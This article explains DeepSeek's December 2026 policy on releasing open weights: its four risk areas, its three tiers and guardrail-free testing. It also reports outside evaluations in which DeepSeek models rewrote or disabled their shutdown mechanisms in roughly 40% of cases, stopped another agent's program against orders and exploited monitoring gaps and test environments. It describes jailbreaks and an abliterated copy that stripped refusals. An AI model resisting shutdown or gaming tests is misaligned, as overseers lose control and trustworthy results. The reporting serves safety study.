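# DeepSeek's December 2026 policy on when it will release model weights

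## What DeepSeek published and why weights are a special case

The "DeepSeek AI Systemic Risk Management Policy Summary" sets out when the Chinese AI company DeepSeek will publish the weights of its models, the learned numbers that let anyone run a model on their own computers. DeepSeek posted it on the Transparency Center page of its website on the evening of 3 December 2026. ChinaTechNews, in *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), gives its length as 12 pages. The central rule is that DeepSeek compares each new model with the strongest existing models and applies stricter conditions for publishing its weights as the model nears the world's best in any of four areas of danger. If a model matches or passes the world's leading models in one of those areas, DeepSeek may publish the weights only when its own analysis shows a documented margin between the remaining danger and a level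 the company has ruled out.

The summary stayed on the page for less than a day. On 4 December the Chinese news site Guancha (观察者网), in *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), reported that DeepSeek had removed it from the website, and published pictures of the Transparency Center page from both days. Guancha gave no reason for the removal. By 5 December, neither the Chinese nor the English press had reported an explanation from DeepSeek, a restored page or a revised version. Only Guancha reported the removal; ChinaTechNews covered the policy at length a day later without mentioning it. The pictures are good evidence that the page changed, but weaker evidence that DeepSeek removed the file itself, which had its own address on a DeepSeek server. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) had linked to that address.

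Public accounts of the text therefore rely on press reports and saved copies. Several reporters wrote about it on the first evening or the next morning. ITHome (IT之家), in *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件* (2026), summarised the opening and included images, while Guancha worked from copies that social media users had saved. The accounts agree on the four areas of danger, the three classes into which DeepSeek sorts its models and the condition for the highest class. They differ in detail and sometimes in translation, so the exact wording of a clause is less certain than its general meaning.

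### DeepSeek and its models

DeepSeek began in Hangzhou in July 2023, according to a company profile by the analysis firm Exovera (2025). Most people outside China first heard of it in January 2025, when it released R1, a model that works through a problem in writing before it answers. R1 was strong, and anyone could download it. Webster (2026) recalls in *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* that the release came as a surprise. By August 2026, Webster writes, the closed models of OpenAI and Anthropic were competing with cheaper models from DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Z.ai and Moonshot. Customers could run the cheaper models on their own machines and adapt them. Webster adds that observers had speculated since R1 that the Chinese government would eventually force a more closed approach, but the open releases continued.

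DeepSeek's safety work did not always keep pace with its models. When DeepSeek released V3.2 with open weights in December 2025, it ranked the model slightly behind the top American systems. The newsletter Transformer, in *The problem with DeepSeek*, called the model impressive but objected that DeepSeek had apparently run no safety tests before releasing it.

By late 2026 DeepSeek had moved on to its V4 line and had begun to pay for outside testing. It commissioned Concordia AI, an AI safety and governance organisation, to examine V4 Pro 0813. The resulting *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) came out on 26 November, a week before the policy. Concordia AI states that it designed the tests, ran them and interpreted the results, that DeepSeek did not review, revise or veto the findings, and that the two sides agreed the fee in advance, whatever the outcome. Those are sensible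 terms for a paid evaluation, but Concordia AI also wrote, with the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the risk framework that DeepSeek draws on for its red lines, the levels of danger that a release must not reach.

People can use DeepSeek's models through its website or its programming interface (API), or they can download the weights, which DeepSeek releases mostly under the MIT licence, according to ChinaTechNews. That licence allows anyone to use, copy, alter and sell the material for any purpose, provided they keep the copyright notice and the licence text with it. Someone who used a downloaded DeepSeek model to write malware would break criminal law in many countries but would not breach the licence. So when DeepSeek publishes weights on these terms, it gives up most of its contractual control over users as well as its technical control.

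### Weights and hosted service

A language model consists of a fixed design and a very large collection of numbers, called weights. Training adjusts these numbers until the model predicts text well. To produce an answer, a computer combines the user's text with the weights in a long series of multiplications and additions, generating one word fragment at a time. Anyone who has the weights and a description of the design can run the model offline, without the developer's help or knowledge.

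In an open-weight release, a developer publishes those numbers for anyone to download. Press reports, especially Chinese ones, tend to call this "open source", which is a little loose. Strictly, open source would also include the code and the information about the data needed to rebuild the model, and many developers who publish weights withhold some of that.

In a hosted service, the developer keeps the weights on servers it controls, and users reach the model through a web page or an API. Because every request passes through those servers, the developer can surround the model with filters and monitors. For example, one program might block a question about making a nerve agent, and another might flag an account that sends thousands of requests to probe other people's networks. These service-level guardrails are separate software and are not part of the weights.

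Liu Xiaojie (刘晓洁, 2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, reports that DeepSeek handles weights differently because, once they are out, it has less control over what others do with them, and downloaders do not get the guardrails. A developer who finds criminals using a hosted model can close their accounts, tighten a filter or switch the model off the same day. After an open-weight release, the developer can delete its own download page but not the copies other people have saved. DeepSeek later took down its summary of the policy, though Guancha could still describe it afterward.

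A safety test has to achieve more for released weights than for a hosted model. The developer of a hosted model can correct mistakes after launch as evidence comes in, but for weights the test before release is very nearly the last check. Its result also has to hold for longer, because a test measures what the testers could get out of the model at that date, with the tools they had. The weights do not change afterwards, but the software people connect to them improves and computing power gets cheaper, so a model that was of little use to an attacker at release may be more useful two years later.

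ChinaTechNews reports that in Concordia AI's evaluation, a DeepSeek model without the provider's guardrails tried to rewrite its shutdown script 40% of the time. With the guardrails, which the website has and the downloaded model lacks, the rate was 12%. This is one behaviour in one set of tests, and the gap may be wider or narrower elsewhere, but it shows that results from the hosted product can be a poor guide to the model people download. DeepSeek therefore commits to guardrail-free evaluation, in which it switches the filters off and tests the model as a downloader would run it.

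The weights themselves carry some protection, because developers train their models to decline certain requests. But users can modify the weights they download, usually by fine-tuning, which is a further and much shorter round of training on examples the user picks. A hospital can fine-tune a model on its own style of medical notes. Someone with worse intentions can fine-tune it on examples of compliance until it stops refusing, or on specialist material to add knowledge of a dangerous subject that it lacked at release. The model in use then differs from the one DeepSeek tested. A hosted service can offer fine-tuning too, but its developer sees the training examples and can reject them.

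Money and hardware limit what people can do with open weights. Under Webster's definition, anyone *with access to the needed computing power* can use an open-weights model however they like, but the largest models need specialised chips that few individuals own. However, such machines are easy to rent by the hour, and other companies download open weights and sell access to them, and may or may not add their own filters. The need for hardware therefore deters casual users more than determined ones, and does little to stop a well-funded group.

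DeepSeek values the same features of open weights that worry it. According to Guancha's account of the saved text, the company begins by reaffirming its commitment to open weights and does not regard openness in itself as a risk. It argues that published weights speed up academic research and economic innovation and let outsiders inspect and verify how a model behaves. An organisation that runs the model on its own machines keeps its data in-house, can build defences that suit its needs and depends less on any single provider. All these benefits require users to have the weights and be free to work on them. DeepSeek cannot remove that freedom without losing the benefits, so it can only choose which models to publish and what to do to them before release.

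### Systemic risk and the two channels

DeepSeek's policy covers only "systemic risk", meaning large-scale harm that the most capable general-purpose models could cause. National Business Daily (每日经济新闻), in *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策* (2026), reproduces the passage in which DeepSeek introduces the term. DeepSeek writes that more and more studies indicate that frontier models may already show the potential for consequences on a systemic scale. This claim is about frontier models in general, not DeepSeek's own. The passage also adopts "systemic risk" as the company's single term for what others also call frontier risk. The European Union's AI Act uses the same term for risks from the most capable general-purpose models.

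ITHome also reports that DeepSeek sees the danger in "high-impact dual-use capabilities", skills that are both valuable and harmful. A model that is good at finding software flaws helps both the engineers who repair them and the attackers who exploit them. The company names four areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably steer, correct or shut down an AI system. DeepSeek does not include wrong answers, biased answers or copyright disputes, which are far more common.

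The policy is also internal. According to National Business Daily, DeepSeek describes it as the company's framework for assessing and managing the systemic risks of its own models. A company ethics committee oversees it and considers major revisions. The framework is not a law or a licence condition, and regulators and customers have no evident way to enforce it. The word "summary" in the title suggests that there is a longer text DeepSeek has not published. Removing the summary from a public page does not repeal the internal rules, which may well still be in force, but it does make it harder for outsiders to hold DeepSeek to them.

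DeepSeek's framework covers two release channels, which the company assesses separately. ifeng Tech (凤凰网科技), in *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026), lists them as open-weight release and access through the website and API. ChinaTechNews reports that each channel needs its own approval, so a model cleared for hosted service does not automatically qualify for download. It also reports that DeepSeek mainly has to decide which channel suits a given model and under what conditions, and does not treat openness as a yes-or-no matter.

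The case for two assessments follows from DeepSeek's view, reported by Liu, that systemic risk depends on how a model tends to behave, what resources it can use and where it is deployed, as well as on its capabilities. DeepSeek controls much of this in a hosted service, where it chooses the model's tools, sets limits on each account and can monitor use. Once someone downloads the weights, they make those choices and can connect the model to anything. The same weights can therefore pose an acceptable risk when hosted and an unacceptable one when downloaded, so a single assessment would be too strict for the hosted service or too lax for the download.

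Under the policy, DeepSeek could sell access to a strong model while withholding its weights, a situation its customers have seldom faced so far. ChinaTechNews points out that users abroad who run DeepSeek's models on private machines, to avoid sending sensitive data to outside servers, might get the most capable models only through the API. Their local systems would then depend on older or less risky releases. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026), an English report under Liu's byline, instead stresses that DeepSeek presents the framework as a way to manage the risks while preserving the value of open source.

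DeepSeek also intends to repeat the assessment. Guancha describes checks during training, at deployment and at major version updates, with continued monitoring in between. If safety scores fall below expectations or swing abnormally, DeepSeek says it will trace the cause and adjust the training data, the training method or its detection systems. Those corrections can reach every user of a hosted model with the next update, but once people have downloaded a model's weights, the corrections can improve only the next release, and users may keep running the old one.

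## The four risks and how a model is tested for them

DeepSeek assesses each model in four areas and does not consider dangers outside them, so the assessment depends heavily on how those areas are defined.

### The four risk areas

DeepSeek is concerned that AI makes it easier for malicious people to carry out cyberattacks and chemical or biological attacks. According to Liu's summary of the text, a model can, for instance, help someone design and develop a weapon, and the damage from both kinds of attack can spread widely. Few people can write a working exploit, a program that uses a software flaw to break into a system, and even fewer know how to handle dangerous organisms. A model that supplies some of the missing skill increases the number of people who could do serious harm, even if it doesn't help the best experts.

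DeepSeek treats chemistry and biology as a single area and leaves out radiological and nuclear weapons. The EU's otherwise similar code of practice includes both, as does *Security Stress Test* (2026), for which the US research group FAR.AI attacked a DeepSeek model's safeguards. Combining chemistry and biology also creates a practical difficulty, because a model can be strong in chemistry and ordinary in biology. Concordia AI avoided this in its own assessment by testing each subject separately.

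Harmful manipulation means changing people's behaviour or beliefs on a large scale through persuasion or deception. It is a systemic risk because one model can hold a very large number of conversations at once and adapt each to the person, whereas a fraudster can work on only a few victims at a time. Testers have trouble separating harmful manipulation from ordinary persuasion, because advertising and political argument also try to change beliefs, and a model needs some ability to persuade if it is to teach well.

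Loss of control means that people can no longer steer or stop a model. Zhao Pengchao (赵鹏超, 2026), in *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”*, a report for the Beijing News, lists the behaviours that DeepSeek includes under this risk. A model might copy itself to other machines (self-replication), make itself more capable (self-improvement), deceive people, or resist changes to its existing goals. It might also seek power, which in AI safety usually means gathering money, computing resources or access rights that its task does not require. DeepSeek also includes a model creating or improving AI systems on its own. Companies pay for coding models that help them build AI systems, so testers have to judge when such help becomes autonomous. The list also includes 模型自我推理, literally the model's "self-reasoning". It is unclear what DeepSeek means by this, because current models routinely reason through problems by themselves.

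Cyberattacks and chemical or biological attacks normally involve a person who wants to do harm and a model that helps. Testers can pose as that person and see whether they get useful help. Loss of control can happen without a malicious person, so testers have to give the model an ordinary task and watch whether it does something nobody asked for. Manipulation can happen with or without a malicious person, since a propagandist may order it or a model may mislead its own user during a task.

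### Three questions in order

According to Cheng Qian (程茜, 2026), in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*, DeepSeek's testers ask in turn, for each area, what the model is capable of, whether it tends to use that capability, and whether the mitigations available in the release channel can reduce the resulting risk to an acceptable level. ifeng Tech lists the matching tests as evaluations of capability, propensity and how well the mitigations work.

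The order is sensible, because how readily a model would help with a cyberattack and what would prevent it from doing so matter little unless the model is able to help. DeepSeek mentions the channel only in the question about mitigations, where the answer can differ between the hosted service and the download.

Cheng reports that DeepSeek then combines the test results with a risk model, which describes step by step how a capability could lead to harm. For each harm, DeepSeek records its likelihood and severity, how uncertain that judgement is, and where the uncertainty comes from. Cheng, Zhao and Liu don't name any benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) that DeepSeek will use, or any score that would settle any of the questions. ChinaTechNews reports that DeepSeek relies on expert judgement and sets no fixed numerical limits.

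The assessment that DeepSeek commissioned from Concordia AI gives a better idea of how the questions work in practice, because Concordia AI divided its tests in much the same way. Le Monde Informatique's *DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) describes an 84-page document covering 36 evaluations: 16 of capabilities, 13 of behaviour and propensity, and 7 of resistance to attack. The model was V4 Pro 0813, which DeepSeek launched on 13 August. (Cheng dates the document to 25 November, while Concordia AI's own web page carries the date 26 November.)

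Concordia AI tested the model with and without additional guardrails. It compared the results with those of the previous version, V4 Pro 0424, and of Z.AI's GLM 5.3, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol. Only GPT 5.6 Sol comes from an American company, so the comparison is more useful for placing DeepSeek among Chinese open-weight models than for judging how far it is from the best closed ones. Concordia AI worked through an API, sending requests and studying the answers without examining or altering the weights.

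### What the model can do

Concordia AI found V4 Pro 0813 less capable than the best models, open or closed, in all five areas it tested. It was most concerned about misuse in cyberattacks and biology.

In cyber offence, the model can help users find and exploit software flaws, which makes it easier for less skilled people to break into systems. It cannot currently carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. According to Le Monde Informatique, it falls short mainly in complex scenarios that require a long series of actions. These limits may not last long, because developers are working hard, for legitimate reasons, to make models better at long tasks.

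The biology results are harder to interpret, because benchmarks test knowledge in writing and making a weapon also takes materials, equipment and practical skill. The model scored above human baselines on selected benchmarks, and Concordia AI concludes that it may reduce knowledge barriers for some dual-use tasks, such as working out why a laboratory experiment failed or interpreting DNA and protein sequences. According to Le Monde Informatique, the evaluators caution that the scores do not establish that the model can contribute to every stage of developing a biological weapon. In chemistry, the model has substantial knowledge but does not match the strongest of the compared models in difficult reasoning or in knowledge of hazardous compounds.

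On loss of control, Concordia AI found limited ability to self-replicate, self-improve or act covertly over long periods. On manipulation, it found the August model less capable of covert manipulation than the April version, because its attempts are easier to spot. Newer models seldom lose a skill outright, so perhaps further safety training made the August model less willing to manipulate, which made its attempts clumsier.

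In capability tests, a model that refuses a task scores the same as one that fails it, so refusals can make a model look less capable than it is. This error may do little harm if the model is hosted, but someone who downloads the weights may be able to remove the refusals and use the skill. Concordia AI checked its logs for refusals. It also checked for contamination, which occurs when benchmark questions appear in a model's training data and raise its score.

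The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, has also placed DeepSeek behind the leaders. In April 2026 it evaluated the first version of V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five domains and put the model's capabilities about eight months behind the frontier. This appears to be CAISI's most recent evaluation of a DeepSeek model. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out in July, but it concerns Moonshot's model. One of its benchmarks, ExploitBench, measures whether a model can build a complete working exploit when given a known software flaw.

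A test like ExploitBench is more useful to DeepSeek than an overall lag in months, because DeepSeek judges each area separately and a model that is eight months behind on average can be much closer in one subject. In its 2025 tests, CAISI found that the best American model beat DeepSeek V3.1 on almost every benchmark, but the margin varied widely and was largest in software engineering and cyber tasks. The eight-month figure also describes a version that DeepSeek replaced in August, and it measures only capability.

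The agreement between Concordia AI and CAISI is somewhat less reassuring than it looks, because neither tester's backer would have gained from a higher score. CAISI belongs to a government that wants to show an American lead. DeepSeek, which paid for Concordia AI's assessment, can publish weights more easily if its models are rated weak in dangerous skills. There is no sign that either interest distorted the results, and Concordia AI's terms gave DeepSeek no say over them.

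### Whether it is inclined to do it

DeepSeek explains propensity with the example of deception. According to Liu, it distinguishes a model that is able to deceive from one that is able to but has no inclination to do so. Both could write a convincing lie if a novelist asked for one, but they would behave differently when a lie helped them finish a job, for example when a test had failed and the user wanted to hear that it had passed.

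Testers measure propensity by building situations of this kind and counting how often the model acts harmfully. The rate depends on the situation as much as on the model, and small changes in the instructions can change it a lot. On manipulation, Concordia AI found that V4 Pro 0813 avoids persuasion on harmful topics much more often than its predecessor, but still clearly less often than the other models in the comparison.

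The shutdown result attracted the most attention. Concordia AI's own summary confirms the press figures of 40% without guardrails and 12% with them, but specifies that these are shares of the "relevant cases". Neither the summary nor ChinaTechNews, which repeated the percentages, gives the number of cases.

The precision of these percentages depends heavily on the number of cases. If Concordia AI ran 25 cases in each condition, the 95% confidence intervals would be about 23% to 59% for the unguarded model and 4% to 30% for the guarded one. Those ranges overlap, so the guardrails' effect could be large or modest. With 250 cases in each condition, the ranges would be about 34% to 46% and 9% to 17%, and the difference would be beyond reasonable doubt. Without the number of cases, the percentages are evidence that the behaviour is common in this kind of test, but the exact ratio between them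 is unreliable.

A similar figure had appeared a month earlier, but it came from separate tests of a different model. Reuters' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026), published on 27 October, describes 34 evaluations of V4.1 Flash-1017, which DeepSeek had released ten days before. Fangcun AI, a Beijing group whose core members come from Tsinghua University, ran the evaluations. After a warning that shutdown was imminent, the model disabled the shutdown mechanism in 39% of tests. When the testers explicitly told it to allow shutdown, the rate fell to 2%.

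Two groups found the same tendency in two DeepSeek models, so neither result is likely to be a fluke of one test. Reuters reports that Fangcun AI thinks the model's "drive to finish the job can still override caution". The group's comparison also suggests this, because the model mostly complied once told to, and a model bent on its own survival would presumably have resisted whatever its instructions were. But in a separate long task, the model stopped another AI agent's program to free up memory, despite clear orders not to interfere with it.

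Fangcun AI also reported that the model did better than earlier V4 systems in several tests, including scenarios involving blackmail or access to dangerous tools. But it could still exploit gaps in monitoring and follow deceptive instructions during long tasks.

For an open-weight release, the 39% rate is probably a safer guide than the 2% rate to what a careless downloader would get. In a hosted service, DeepSeek can instruct the model in every conversation to allow shutdown, but whoever runs downloaded weights writes their own instructions and may not think to include that one.

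All these rates are also in doubt because the model may have known it was being tested. Concordia AI saw frequent signs of this "evaluation awareness" on some well-known benchmarks, including one for shutdown resistance, and advises care in interpreting those results. A model that suspects a test may behave better than it would in real use, which would make the 40% figure too low. Or it may treat the scenario as a puzzle with no real consequences and do things it would not do on a real company's servers, which would make the figure too high. Concordia AI also noticed some tendency for the model to search for answers directly or exploit weaknesses in the test environment instead of solving problems the normal way. This makes scores less reliable and is also a small example of the conduct that loss-of-control tests are meant to detect.

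### Whether the mitigations are enough

According to Cheng, DeepSeek has three layers of mitigation. The first is training, in which DeepSeek filters the data before the main run and afterwards uses high-quality labelled examples to strengthen the model's safe behaviour. The second is the guardrails around the hosted service. The third, for open-weight releases, is a model card (a public description of the model and its tests), a technical report where appropriate, and licence and acceptable-use terms that cover the harms DeepSeek has identified. Someone who downloads the weights gets the safety training and the documents, but not the hosted guardrails. The documents help honest companies deploy the model safely but will not stop anyone who means harm.

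So for a downloaded model, the answer depends almost wholly on the training, and outside tests suggest that DeepSeek's training does not hold up well under attack. The usual attack is a jailbreak, a request worded to get past a model's refusals. In May, FAR.AI reported on V4 Pro, which DeepSeek had released the month before. Attackers with little skill got past the safeguards in 98% to 100% of attempts in every field tested, from weapons of mass destruction to cyberattacks and terrorism. A published jailbreak for the previous DeepSeek model still worked on V4 Pro unchanged.

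According to Stan (2026), in *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control*, Concordia AI found that the August version was much safer than the April release, but that skilled attackers can get around the safeguards on which the gains depend. Concordia AI's summary reports that safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, depending on the area, under adaptive jailbreaks, in which the attacker changes tactics in response to the model's answers. Both Concordia AI and FAR.AI found that the model refuses harmful requests in ordinary conditions but that attackers can get it to comply. Their figures are not directly comparable, because FAR.AI measured how often attacks succeeded and Concordia AI measured how far safety scores dropped.

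Guardrails recovered part of the loss, raising resistance to attack by 18.2 to 47.3 points, with the largest gain in biology. Even that gain is smaller than the largest loss, so in at least one area the guarded model under attack remained well below its normal score. Concordia AI rates the model with guardrails as at least as safe as the comparable open-weight models it tested, but the model breaks safety rules much more often without guardrails.

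These results give DeepSeek a good reason to ask the question separately for each channel. They also put the burden of proof on any developer who wants to publish the weights of a model more dangerous than V4 Pro 0813. That developer would have to show that the model's capabilities are tolerable even if its safeguards fail, or build safeguards much stronger than the ones Concordia AI tested.

### Guardrail-free evaluation

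A guardrail-free evaluation turns off only the filters on DeepSeek's servers. The model keeps its safety training, which is part of the weights. According to Zhao, this means the model is tested in nearly the same state as when outsiders have it.

The accounts differ slightly on when DeepSeek requires testing without guardrails. Liu writes that every model DeepSeek plans to release with open weights must be tested this way in all four risk areas, and Zhao's wording is consistent with that. Cheng mentions the requirement only among the extra conditions for the middle of DeepSeek's three risk classes. The broader reading is more likely, since ChinaTechNews also describes this testing before any open-weight release, though it lists it again among the conditions for the middle class.

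CAISI had already tested DeepSeek's bare models in 2025, when it compared V3.1 and two versions of R1 with American models. It ran the downloaded weights on local machines instead of using the company's API, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, so its results describe the models without any service's filters. Any outsider with enough computing power can check DeepSeek's guardrail-free results in the same way, which is not possible with its hosted service, but only after the weights have been released.

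The approximation is good for downloaders who run the model as released. It is weaker for those who connect the model to powerful tools or give it unusual instructions, though testers can imitate both without changing the weights. It is weakest for people who change the weights.

### Models that users have altered

In November 2026, an intruder replaced the copy of DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash run by Prime Intellect, a company that runs open models for paying customers. The replacement was an "abliterated" copy, modified to reduce or remove refusals, and it answered customers' requests for about 53 hours, from 8 to 10 November. Prime Intellect's *Notice regarding deepseek/deepseek-v4.1-flash, 8 to 10 November 2026* states that the altered weights were already available to the public, so the intruder did not have to make them.

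Prime Intellect then tested the altered weights on three standard collections of harmful requests. The original model had refused 98 of 100 requests in the first collection, 304 of 313 in the second and 198 of 240 in the third. The altered copy refused 1, 2 and 0. The company found no effect on two capability benchmarks, one of difficult science questions and one of tasks that require software tools.

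In a guardrail-free evaluation on those three collections, the original V4.1 Flash would have refused most harmful requests. That result would have been accurate for the original but not for the altered copy that Prime Intellect's customers were using. The capability scores, however, applied to both. For an open-weight release, a model's capabilities therefore deserve more weight than its inclinations, at least where the danger comes from people who misuse it. A determined attacker can change those inclinations, and others can use the altered copy without knowing how to make one.

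The capability result is not entirely reliable either. Removing refusals did not change the model's skills, but fine-tuning on specialist material can add new ones. To estimate how much it could add, testers would have to fine-tune the candidate themselves with a realistic amount of money and data, then repeat the capability tests. They would have to do this under tight security, since the fine-tuned model might be more dangerous than the original.

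DeepSeek does not appear to require tests of retrained models. Cheng, whose account follows the 12-page text most closely, mentions none, and neither do Zhao, Liu or ChinaTechNews. All four could have missed such a requirement, but it would be a notable omission, because the requirement would go further than the guardrail-free test they all describe. The closest condition in Cheng's account is that, for the middle risk class, DeepSeek is to prefer mitigations that remain effective after release. A strict reading would require some testing of altered models, because the company could hardly know which mitigations remain effective without trying to remove them. A looser reading would let DeepSeek choose mitigations on general grounds and test only the original model.

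Concordia AI's assessment does not fill the gap, since a tester working through an API cannot alter the weights. Prime Intellect's figures partly fill it for misuse, covering refusals and general skill. But the company did not report how the altered copy behaves when someone tries to shut it down, or whether it deceives its users more often. Removing refusals might leave those tendencies unchanged or make them worse, and which is true of DeepSeek's models seems to be unknown.

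## How comparison with other models sets the tier

DeepSeek tests the candidate, the model it is thinking of releasing, in each risk area and compares the results with those of other models. It uses this comparison, not the test results alone, to place the candidate in one of three tiers: L1, L2 or L3. The higher the tier, the more DeepSeek has to do before it publishes the model's weights.

### The sorting rule

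DeepSeek compares a candidate with two groups of existing models. According to Zhao, the open-weight reference set consists of the strongest models that anyone can currently download, and the frontier reference set consists of the world's leading models that developers offer only through a controlled interface. DeepSeek makes the comparison separately in each of the four risk areas, so every candidate gets four tiers.

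Take one area, such as cyberattacks. Let *s* be the candidate's score, *O* the best score in the open-weight reference set and *F* the score that represents the frontier reference set. The rule is then:

- L1: *s* < *O*
- L2: *O* ≤ *s* < *F*
- L3: *s* ≥ *F*

A tie puts the candidate in the higher tier, so a model that equals the best downloadable model is L2, and one that equals the frontier is L3.

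The press accounts don't explain whether a candidate has to match the best model in the frontier reference set *F*, or just one of its members, to be rated L3. If the set contained models that scored 70, 76 and 80, a candidate that scored 74 would be L2 on the first reading and L3 on the second. Cheng writes only that an L2 model is below the reference set. Guancha writes that it is still below the area's top frontier models, which favours the first, more lenient reading.

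The rule can also assign two tiers at once if an open-weight model outscores the closed ones. Suppose that in some area the best open-weight model scored 80 and the best closed model 75. A candidate scoring 77 would be L1 because it is below the best open-weight model, and L3 because it is above the best closed model. The press accounts do not cover this case, which could arise because a closed model can lead overall and still trail in one of the four areas.

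### What each tier requires

| Tier | Score in the risk area | What DeepSeek must do before publishing weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the best open-weight model | Routine safety evaluation, including a guardrail-free test |
| L2 | At or above the best open-weight model, below the frontier | Red-line analysis; strict mitigation, preferring measures that still work after release; guardrail-free evaluation, with staged release considered; explicit approval from the ethics committee |
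| L3 | At or above the frontier | Red-line analysis that shows a documented safety margin; approval from the ethics committee; probably the other L2 conditions as well |

L1 models do not need a red-line analysis, which checks whether the danger that remains after mitigation stays below levels the company has ruled out. Liu reports that DeepSeek may put an L1 model online and publish its weights once the model passes the applicable safety evaluations.

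For L2, DeepSeek has to meet all the listed conditions, but some are less demanding than others. Committee approval is a clear yes or no. DeepSeek only has to consider staged release, which usually means giving a model to a small group first and widening access if nothing goes wrong. It also only has to prefer lasting mitigations, so it could rely on weaker measures if it found nothing better.

Cheng lists the L2 conditions only under L2 and describes L3 only in terms of the red-line analysis and the margin. Read literally, that would exempt the most dangerous models from some of the conditions that apply to less dangerous ones. Other accounts fill in most of what Cheng leaves out. Liu and Zhao both report that the committee must approve open-weight releases at L2 and above, and Liu reports that every model DeepSeek plans to publish goes through guardrail-free testing. Yicai Global also groups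 L2 and L3 together when it describes the requirements. Of the remaining conditions, strict mitigation probably applies at L3 in practice, because DeepSeek could hardly show a safety margin for a frontier-level model without it. Whether DeepSeek must also consider staged release at L3 is uncertain, though it would be strange to consider it for a weaker model and not for a stronger one.

The accounts are less clear about hosted models. Cheng describes mitigation and committee approval as conditions for L2 models in general, but applies the guardrail-free test and the consideration of staged release only to open-weight releases. Liu and Zhao mention committee approval only for publishing weights. If approval is required only in that case, DeepSeek could put an L2 or L3 model on its own website without the committee's approval, though it would still have to assess that channel separately.

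### A worked classification

The scores in this example are invented. Each runs from 0 to 100, and a higher score means more dangerous capability.

| Risk area | Best open-weight model | Frontier | Candidate | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | 62 | 78 | 64 | L2 |
| Chemical and biological | 55 | 71 | 41 | L1 |
| Harmful manipulation | 66 | 69 | 71 | L3 |
| Loss of control | 48 | 64 | 48 | L2 |
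| Average | 57.75 | 70.5 | 56 | Not used |

In chemistry and biology, the candidate is well behind models that anyone can download, so DeepSeek needs only its routine evaluation. The candidate is slightly ahead of the best open-weight model in cyberattacks and level with that model in loss of control, so both areas require a red-line analysis and the L2 conditions. In manipulation, it is ahead of the frontier, so DeepSeek has to show a safety margin.

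If DeepSeek meets the conditions in the first three areas but cannot show a margin in the fourth, manipulation, the policy bars it from publishing the weights. Meeting the conditions in three areas does not make up for failing in the fourth, because everyone who downloads the model also gets its persuasive skill. ChinaTechNews confirms that reaching the frontier in *any* area triggers the strictest conditions. DeepSeek could still offer the model as a hosted service if its assessment of that channel allowed it.

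According to ifeng Tech, DeepSeek may also pause the release, switch to another version of the model or remove the dangerous capability when it finds the remaining risk unacceptable. If further training lowered the manipulation score from 71 to 67, the candidate would drop to L2 in that area, and DeepSeek could publish it after meeting the L2 conditions. But DeepSeek would need to check that the training had removed the skill and not just made the model less likely to use it.

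The averages show why DeepSeek doesn't use overall rank. The candidate averages 56, below the best open-weight model's 57.75. If DeepSeek sorted models by average, this one would be L1, and the company could publish it after a routine evaluation even though it was the most capable manipulator in the comparison. Its low chemistry and biology score pulls down the average but doesn't make the model less useful to a propagandist.

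The same argument applies within the combined chemical and biological area, where an average could hide a strong score in one subject. DeepSeek could avoid this by using the higher of the two scores, but the accounts do not mention such a rule.

### Capability, risk and test scores

The accounts differ on what DeepSeek compares. Liu writes that an L1 model has lower *capability* than the strongest open-weight model. Guancha refers to performance on the relevant benchmarks. Cheng writes that an L1 model has lower *risk*. These comparisons would often, but not always, give the same tier.

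Suppose a candidate is slightly worse than the best open-weight model at finding software flaws but far more willing to attack real systems. It would be L1 if DeepSeek compares capability, but could be L2 if DeepSeek compares risk, which also depends on propensity and safeguards. A more worrying case is a very capable model with strong refusals, which might count as low risk and be placed in a lower tier. Someone could then download it and remove the refusals. Capability is therefore the safer basis for sorting models whose weights DeepSeek plans to publish. DeepSeek probably does mean capability, since most of the accounts, including TechNode and ifeng Tech, describe the top tier in those terms.

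Benchmark scores measure capability imperfectly, and the errors matter most near a threshold. Suppose the best open-weight model solves 63% of 200 cyber tasks and the candidate solves 61%. The lower score suggests L1, but if the tasks are independent, the standard error of the difference is about 4.9 percentage points, so the two-point gap could easily be due to chance. DeepSeek would need roughly 4,500 tasks per model to be confident about so small a gap, or somewhat fewer if both models attempted the same tasks. Few dangerous-capability tests are anywhere near that size. A sensible rule would treat a score just below the open-weight model's as a match and put the candidate in the higher tier. DeepSeek's reliance on expert judgement at least allows this.

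DeepSeek also has to test the closed models from outside, where their developers' filters block many requests about weapons or hacking. Unless the testers corrected for blocked requests, *F* would be too low and a candidate would reach L3 sooner than it should. That error is cautious. But if the candidate itself refuses some tasks, *s* is also too low, and this second error makes the candidate reach L3 later than it should.

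The choice of models also matters, and its effect is easier to predict. *O* is the highest score in its set, so adding a model can raise it but never lower it. The same holds for *F* if DeepSeek uses the best frontier model. Adding a model to either set can therefore lower a candidate's tier but never raise it. A company that wanted to publish more freely would search widely for strong rivals to include. That isn't necessarily improper, because a set that missed the strongest downloadable model would be wrong. But it means outsiders need to know which models are in each set, when DeepSeek chose them and which benchmarks it used. Guancha ends its report by asking how DeepSeek will rate its next major model internally, which the published rule does not settle.

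### Yardsticks that move

ChinaTechNews reports that DeepSeek compares a candidate with the strongest downloadable model available at the time. Other developers keep releasing better models, so a candidate's tier depends partly on when DeepSeek makes the comparison.

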